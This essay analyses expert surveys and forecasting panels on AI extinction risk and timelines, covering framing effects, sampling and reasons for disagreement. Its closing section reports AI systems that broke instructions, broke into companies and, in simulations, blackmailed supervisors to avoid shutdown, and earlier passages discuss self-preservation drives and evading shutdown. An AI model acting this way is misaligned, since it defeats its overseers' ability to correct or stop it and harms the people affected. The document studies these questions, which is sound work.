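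Dietterich is right that the question about the long-run effects of HLMI requires respondents to suppose that such machines exist. But the better-known question is only about "future AI advances", and a researcher who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero. In 2023 the median answer to both was 5 per cent, so the assumption of HLMI cannot explain that figure.

Mentioning extinction may still affect people's answers. Grace points out that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. That addresses the order of the questions, but not the worry that people take a possibility more seriously once a researcher asks them to put a number on it. When the UCL team asked an open question instead, very few people brought up extinction.

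Dietterich's refusal is an example of non-response bias, since he left because of his opinions. AI Impacts estimates that about 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Suppose that all of them had his reasons and would have put the chance of extinction at zero, which is surely an exaggeration. The share giving at least 10 per cent in 2023 would then fall from 38–51 per cent, depending on the question, to 32–43 per cent. Refusals like his could therefore lower the figures noticeably, but a large minority would remain.

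Some critics also distrust the survey because of its funders. According to Scientific American, AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to the respondents. AI Impacts publishes its questions, so readers can check them for slanted wording.

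Grace largely agrees with Dietterich that the answers are not careful risk analyses. She calls them rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She still considers them useful because people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and a survey can refute that claim even if every forecast in it is poor.

### Two dates, 56 years apart

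The ESPAI's results show how much wording can matter. The clearest example is the gap between the 2024 forecasts for HLMI (2042) and for the automation of all occupations (2098). AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should hold similar views.

The question that produced the later date is about when all occupations will become fully automatable, which seems to be about what machines could do, just like the question about HLMI. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the definition of HLMI ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." So the gap doesn't seem to come from the time employers need to adopt new machines, though *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains it partly in this way. Perhaps respondents think of a task as something small and self-contained, like translating a page, and believe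 that a job is more than a collection of such tasks. The gap was even larger in earlier rounds, at 105 years in 2022 and 69 in 2023.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the answers. AI Impacts asks some respondents how likely HLMI is by a given year, and asks others for the year by which it will reach a given probability. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, framing effects can shift the estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. A journalist who reports that experts expect HLMI in 2042 is therefore being far too precise.

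Comparisons over time are more trustworthy, because wording that biases answers in one round should bias them the same way in every round. The forecast dates for both HLMI and full automation moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have also moved earlier.

The answers about extinction contain a smaller inconsistency. One version of the question asks about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". This is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome in general. Yet in 2023 this version had a median of 10 per cent, while the general version had a median of 5. As with the rise between 2023 and 2024, the jump from 5 to 10 probably exaggerates the effect. Still, the version that names a mechanism produced the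 higher number, which complicates van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism.

### The "1 in X" experiment

Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks, reported a much larger framing effect in 2023. According to AI Impacts, they gave one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for probabilities in the form "1 in X". The group's estimates of extinction risk fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5 per cent into 1 in 20 million.

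If AI researchers reacted the same way, the ESPAI medians would depend almost entirely on the answer format. Grace thinks this unlikely. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001 per cent and felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 or even 50 per cent, which can hardly be attempts to express a minuscule chance. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and says that even if others confirm it, the lower numbers may not be more reliable. Finally, if thinking about rare events were enough to lower people's estimates, researchers who have thought a lot about the subject should give lower numbers than the rest, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

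Her point about whole numbers works against the idea that respondents have a tiny probability in mind and express it badly, but not against the idea that they have no particular probability in mind. On a scale from 0 to 100, an answer of 5 may just mean "unlikely", and an answer of 1 in 10 million may mean the same thing after an example about lightning. Her point about researchers who have thought a lot is weak on its own, because people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it in the first place.

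In the experiment, Karger and colleagues changed both the form of the answer and the examples that people saw beforehand, so it is hard to know which change had the effect. AI Impacts could find out whether AI researchers react similarly by giving a random group of them the "1 in X" form. In the meantime, it is risky to treat the median as an exact quantity, for example by multiplying it by the world's population to get an expected number of deaths.

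### What the respondents had in mind

Even a sincere answer of 10 per cent is hard to interpret, because "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" covers different outcomes. A researcher who puts extinction at 1 per cent and disempowerment at 9 per cent would give the same answer as one who puts extinction at 9 per cent and disempowerment at 1 per cent.

Grace chose the broad wording to include futures that are effectively the end of humanity even though some people survive. She concedes that we can't tell how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, but says there is some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents mentioned other risks in their comments, and in her experience AI researchers commonly express more concern about things other than extinction. Scientific American describes the headlines of January 2024 as variations on a 5 per cent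 chance that AI could wipe out humanity, a stronger claim than the respondents had made.

Some respondents may not consider disempowerment a disaster. In 2023 the mean probability was 16.2 per cent for extinction or disempowerment but 9 per cent for an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. A person who imagines living comfortably in a world run by machines might call that disempowerment but not extremely bad. The question format may also explain the difference. Respondents had to divide their probability among five outcomes, which leaves less for any one of them than a question about a single outcome does.

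### Who was not invited

AI Impacts invites people who have published at six venues to take its survey, but many of those who work on the most advanced systems no longer publish there. Portfolio reports that, for this reason, the survey's researchers think it probably under-represents people at the frontier companies that build these systems.

This could bias the results in either direction. Employees may play down the dangers of a product they profit from, or they may be more alarmed than outsiders because they see new systems first. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments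 to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. If that happens, researchers elsewhere will have less and less direct knowledge of the systems they are judging.

According to SMARTmania, the non-profit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more, a level he considers absurdly high. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews therefore show that some people inside the companies are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

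Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that AI Impacts had also left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI ethics. Researchers who publish there might well be more concerned about present harms and less about extinction. Mitchell received an invitation but ignored it, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects that those who do reply are more often junior researchers or people keen to be heard.

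### Two press polls

The polls by Cybernews and Svenska Dagbladet are more recent than the ESPAI but much smaller, with 103 and 50 respondents.

Almost 40 per cent of Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the most advanced development, and Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary suspension. Together these are about 55 per cent, which fits the majority for "slowing or stopping" that Sandle reported, so he is very probably describing the same poll, though "stopping" is stronger than "temporary suspension".

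Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error for this figure would be almost 10 percentage points. The true share could be as low as 45 per cent, so the poll does not establish that a majority wants to slow down or pause. The margin also covers only random sampling error, not any bias from people choosing whether to answer the online poll, which took place a few weeks after Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic.

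The 55 per cent can't be compared directly with the 34 per cent of ESPAI respondents who preferred a slower pace in 2024, because AI Impacts asked a different group of people which pace would make them most optimistic. The difference is too large to be chance, and opinion may have changed, but we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the question and the sample.

The poll is more useful where it agrees with larger surveys. According to Alliancy, 37.9 per cent of respondents saw malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 per cent chose economic and political effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer chose AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The ESPAI and the UCL survey also found more concern about what people do with AI than about AI acting against human wishes, so the poll makes that finding a little more secure.

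The Swedish poll is too small to show what share of Nordic experts holds any particular view. The three mathematics professors with the highest estimates in Omni's summary work at the same university and may well have influenced one another. If the newspaper had contacted a different department, the highest estimate might have been much lower. The poll does show that some established academics give high estimates.

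### What holds across wordings

In 2024 about 760 researchers who had published at leading venues put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. Non-response can change the survey's percentages but not this count, so it is wrong to claim that no serious AI researcher worries about such an outcome.

We can also be fairly confident that the typical respondent considers the outcome unlikely but not negligible. In 2023 the median was 5 or 10 per cent for all four wordings of the question, including one that asked only about the next 100 years. The wide disagreement among respondents and the shift in AI forecasts towards earlier dates don't depend on a single wording either.

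The exact numbers are much less reliable. The median can be 5 or 10 per cent depending on whether the question refers to human control, and the expected date of full automation depends on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. The share of all AI researchers who would give at least a 10 per cent chance could easily be a third rather than a half. Respondents were asked for an ordinary probability in all four wordings, so the agreement between wordings does not show that answers would be similar in the "1 in X" form.

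## What do forecasters and expert panels conclude?

Researchers fill in the ESPAI on their own in about a quarter of an hour. Some projects give participants weeks or months and have them read and respond to one another's reasons. A few also reward good forecasts with money. The organisers can ask about the next year or two as well as about 2100, so that they can later check who was right about the near future. Many projects recruit both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

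But few people will give up that much time, so these groups are far smaller than the ESPAI's samples, and their members may be unusual in other ways.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, putting 172 questions about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI to 169 superforecasters and experts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, by Karger and colleagues, participants deliberated in four stages and had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

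Accurate forecasts about human extinction by 2100 are hard to reward, because nobody would be alive to collect for correctly predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the organisers therefore tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The bonuses encourage people to think hard about a distant event, but they reward knowing the crowd's opinion, which may be wrong.

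Experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives median estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 of 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, a ratio of about eight to one. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 6 and 1 per cent. The experts' estimate for AI is lower than the ESPAI medians, but it excludes disempowerment and anything after 2100.

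According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that experts would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute skill at prediction, and team competition for cash prizes would lead them to converge on good estimates. But few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

The format may have been partly to blame. Several participants commented on the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the original reasoning was forgotten. Another doubted that written comment threads were suited to such a complicated subject.

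The experts were also an unusual group, in that about 42 per cent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. They dropped out more often too, at a rate of 51 per cent compared with 19 per cent. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so the gap probably reflects a general difference in outlook as well as different knowledge of AI.

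### Eight more weeks of argument

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction and had too little time to absorb them among a dozen other topics. Before he wrote this, the institute had given the subject more time in an adversarial collaboration, where people who disagree work together to find out why.

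*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks on this one subject in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other people in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned experts. The institute chose the groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

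Participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below 1 trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which people live comfortably under AI rule. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25 to 20 per cent, though three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

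Alexander's explanation looks weak because the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5 per cent.

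The expected change is small partly because of how rational belief works. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event. If it happened, the estimate would fall to 6.2 per cent, and if it didn't, the estimate would rise to 29.7. Weighted by their probabilities, the two results have to average out to the present belief:

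0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

A surprising answer would change the participant's estimate greatly, but four times out of five the answer would change it by less than 5 percentage points.

The two groups agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 per cent, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would still be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450.

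The groups were much closer when they considered the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The median forecast for this range was 30 per cent among the sceptics and 40 per cent among the concerned group. Much of their dispute is therefore about when AI might do great harm. These figures do not mean that the groups agreed on the chance of extinction, because the range also includes much milder outcomes.

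Rosenberg and colleagues trace the rest of the disagreement to more basic assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and were more willing to change their minds after a real demonstration of dangerous abilities. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived on their continents. Both starting points are defensible, and forecasters have no agreed way to decide which is the better comparison for AI.

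The sceptics were also more concerned than their name suggests. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

### The current panel

In June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month. Changes in who replies therefore distort its trends much less than the ESPAI's, although dropout could still affect the results.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report on 339 experts: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies and policy specialists. The researchers sought people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

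The experts disagree a good deal. When they estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of them said more than 81 per cent and another quarter said less than 30 per cent. But Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

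The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which LEAP members forecast when AGI would arrive. To meet the survey's demanding definition, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

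Those dates leave out the 20 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so a forecaster who held exactly these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 40 per cent. The heads of leading AI companies are far less cautious and, according to Murphy and colleagues, predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029.

The next survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about major risks. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that AI causes and that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, today about 830 million people, within five years. They answered separately for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one in which it is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

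| If AI progress is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

It would be wrong to report that LEAP experts expect a 10 per cent chance of such a catastrophe this century, because that figure assumes rapid progress. A forecaster who gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and slow progress a three-in-four chance, and who otherwise agreed with the medians, would arrive at

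0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

It is harder to say how likely the panel considers rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert gave it a 23 per cent chance, but the question was what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best description of events. An expert could expect 23 per cent of panellists to choose "rapid" and still be nearly certain that most would not. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed this out, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

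If AI progress is rapid, the median expert attributes to AI about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If progress is slow, the share is still roughly 30 per cent. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. Some of them expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe of that size happened.

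Estimates are far higher for much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent, and the public's estimate was 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

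### The Delphi study

A June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, found some much more alarming numbers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to famous colleagues.

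The 272 experts answered in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and November, and 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each of the 24 risks. On average, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no additional precautions. With cost-effective precautions, the average was still at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks and above 10 per cent for five: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

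The 18 probabilities do not show that these experts consider disaster almost certain, or that they are vastly more pessimistic than the LEAP panel. The probabilities should not be added together, because the same event could count under several risks. A "catastrophe" also did not have to kill anyone. Financial losses above 100 billion dollars, a total surveillance state, or a power failure across several countries would each qualify.

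Losses could plausibly reach the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set it at 10 billion dollars, then raised it after a trial because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The FBI alone recorded nearly 21 billion dollars in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expects 70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. A 21 per cent chance of a "catastrophe" from weapons and cyberattacks and a 3 per cent chance of extinction therefore refer to events that may differ by billions of deaths.

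LEAP's question about smaller disasters makes a fairer comparison because it has the same financial threshold. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of such an event by 2050, and the panel gave a one-in-four chance that, if it happens by then, it will come by 2031. Together these imply a chance of about 16 per cent by 2031, which is close to many of the Delphi estimates. The match is rough because LEAP also counted any event that killed 50 people, and the Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards. But much of the apparent conflict between the panels disappears when they are asked about similar events.

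The Delphi experts may still be too pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues note that their panelists are AI risk specialists without a record of accurate forecasting, and that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

### Who has forecast better so far?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On the four AI results in the table, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports, both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters did worse:

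| What AI systems achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts had given the outcomes that occurred a probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. This counts in the experts' favour, but less than four independent successes would, because all four results came from the same surge in the abilities of language models. A forecaster who did not foresee that surge was likely to be wrong on all four.

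The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but progress there was slower than either group expected. For 2024, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps the experts did better on AI because they tend to expect fast progress in every field, and AI did progress fast.

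Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts. A median can therefore be a useful forecast even when the individual forecasts are too scattered to count as a consensus.

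More recently, LEAP's experts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that they predicted a 2026 score of 14 per cent on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but an AI system has already scored 33 per cent. The institute says the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

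Some caution is needed, because forecasts that are too low are discovered first. A score in 2026 can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low, but nobody can show that one was too high until 2030. Even so, the errors on AI benchmarks since 2022 have all been underestimates, and it would be unreasonable to treat the panel's expectations about AI abilities as neutral best guesses.

The exact wording of a question can also decide whether a forecast counts as correct. In the 2026 survey, LEAP experts gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The institute did not count the order because the models had already been released.

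### From benchmarks to catastrophe

Tournament participants who had been more accurate on short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results therefore give little support for trusting the experts more about extinction because they foresaw more of the recent progress.

People can forecast a test score by extending a curve through years of earlier scores, but they have no past cases to learn from when they forecast extinction. They have to judge whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals, whether anyone will stop them, and whether some people would survive. A superforecaster's record is also of limited help, since it mostly concerns geopolitical events within a year or two.

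Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. If AI has not wiped out humanity by then, the evidence would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1, because they put the chance of this outcome at 99.62 per cent and the experts put it at 97 per cent. If AI does cause extinction, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

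The errors about benchmarks still matter because LEAP's experts put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. If AI keeps improving faster than they expect, by their own reasoning they should raise their risk estimates, unless they also learn something reassuring about how AI systems behave or how well governments respond.

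## Why do experts disagree, and who counts as an expert?

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risks, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave a median probability of 25 per cent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median AI researcher in the latest ESPAI gave 10 per cent with no deadline, and the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38 per cent for extinction alone. The questions differ, which explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. A journalist who asks what "the experts" think can therefore get very different answers depending on which experts they choose.

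The summit's high figure is unsurprising, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely choose to work on it. One critic guessed that the people invited represent only about 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Even so, their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. Some of them also included outcomes they might not consider bad. For example, one put extinction below 10 per cent and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad.

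### What researchers know about AI safety

Severin Field tried to find out what lies behind such differences for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom he found through the Cambridge fellowship that supported his work. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including these six:

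| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
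| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The safety researchers' averages should be treated with caution, because they all match what just seven people's answers would produce. The first and third rows are more informative. If 77 per cent think researchers should be concerned and 43 per cent think the risks are overstated, at least 20 per cent must think both. Holding both views is reasonable, but a journalist could count those people on either side.

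Field found that experts who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that it will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off, and that the risks are overstated. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent tend to expect it to resist control and think researchers should be worried. Field concludes that experts cluster into two viewpoints, but he measured which beliefs go together and did not sort respondents into groups. Beliefs can be correlated even if most people sit somewhere in the middle, so his results do not show that experts form two camps.

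He also asked how well respondents knew certain concepts from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will find some of the same intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 58 per cent knew as little about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. (The abstract says that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

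But people can understand an idea without knowing its name. Many machine-learning researchers spend every day choosing models that make the fewest errors on their training data, yet forty-three per cent of respondents were just as unfamiliar with the textbook term for this, "empirical risk minimization". Likewise, half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most did not know the technical term for the argument.

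Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means familiarity with the concept accounts for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong, which this figure does not support. The handful of safety researchers, who know the terms and worry a great deal, may account for a good part of even this correlation. The difference was larger on whether we can always turn AI off. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 per cent agreed that we can, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

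Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If so, people who learn the arguments should become more worried. To test this, he gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions hardly moved, and Field could not show that any text had an effect. The test was weak, because the reading took only a few minutes and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past it. But the sceptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration also barely changed their minds, even after weeks of argument.

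The opposite explanation is that worried people go and study the subject. This fits how people become safety researchers, since few would join a safety fellowship without already taking the danger seriously. It also helps explain another of Field's results, that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue that worried people do not understand AI, by the same reasoning that treats the first correlation as proof that sceptics do not understand AI safety. Both processes probably occur, but Field's data do not justify dismissing the sceptics as uninformed.

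*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), the source of Field's categories of objections, compares doubt about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism and proposes ways to reduce it among AI researchers. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 per cent. His approach would make sense if we already knew the sceptics were wrong, but that is still in dispute.

### Companies and universities

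Where people work may matter as much as what they have read, as Field and colleagues found in 25 interviews in 2025. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The team had invited 182 people, whom it found through papers on self-improving AI, specialised workshops, personal contacts and recommendations. Researchers who work on a subject are more likely than others to think it important, so the result does not mean that 80 per cent of the field would agree.

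Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. Academics were also more doubtful about an intelligence explosion. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself, so most of the disagreement was about how fast and how difficult this would be.

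Each side explained the other's opinions. A professor said of universities that "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough", and another interviewee said that academics who raise the subject risk being treated as crackpots. Company researchers said their leaders encourage such discussions. A former company researcher said that people inside had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies need investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Company staff acknowledged that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies.

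Nine of the interviewees were academics and seven worked at the leading companies, so interviewing two or three different people could have changed the pattern. There were also exceptions to it, as one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual and visible.

### Four disputes

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize. By June 2023, Fortune (2023) was reporting that LeCun disagreed with warnings that AI could threaten civilisation. Hinton and Bengio take those warnings seriously. All three understand neural networks about as well as anyone does, so ignorance of the technology cannot explain their disagreement. Four narrower disputes explain more of it.

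Experts disagree about how soon very capable systems will come. In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" and that human-like intelligence will need a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In January he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", and he wants systems that better understand the physical world, according to NYU (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that larger language models will not by themselves lead to AGI, and most respondents to the AAAI survey had similar doubts about current approaches. Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction from AI within the next 30 years, which makes sense only if very capable systems could arrive in that time. The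 median respondent at the summit expected that by 2033 AI would be able to automate over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected AI to run experiments well before it could choose which ones are worth doing. If good research ideas prove hard to automate, progress may stay gradual. But forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated AI progress since 2022, and anyone who expects current methods to stall soon should explain why those forecasts were too low. LeCun could answer that the tests measure the wrong abilities, but he would then need to say what an AI system would have to do to change his mind.

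Experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive explain little of their disagreement about its danger. The summit respondents who expected AGI sooner gave somewhat higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was −0.25, so the dates account for about 6 per cent of the variation in those estimates. Marcus, for example, doubts that language models will lead to AGI, yet he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needs much stronger regulation.

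Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Hinton argues that a system able to set its own subgoals will learn that gaining control helps it achieve almost any other goal. Bengio and the official safety report he chairs also treat the possibility as serious. LeCun thinks it is a mistake to assume that an intelligent system will want to dominate anyone. One of Field's respondents wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

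Recent events count against the strongest version of that last claim. TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, describes reports of advanced AI systems that violated their instructions in tests, broke into real companies and, in simulations, tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Such systems are pursuing something their makers did not ask for, whether or not anyone calls it a goal. But a system can misbehave during a task without having a lasting desire for power, and Hinton's argument is also about that desire. The evidence so far supports an intermediate view, that AI systems can act on harmful goals in particular situations.

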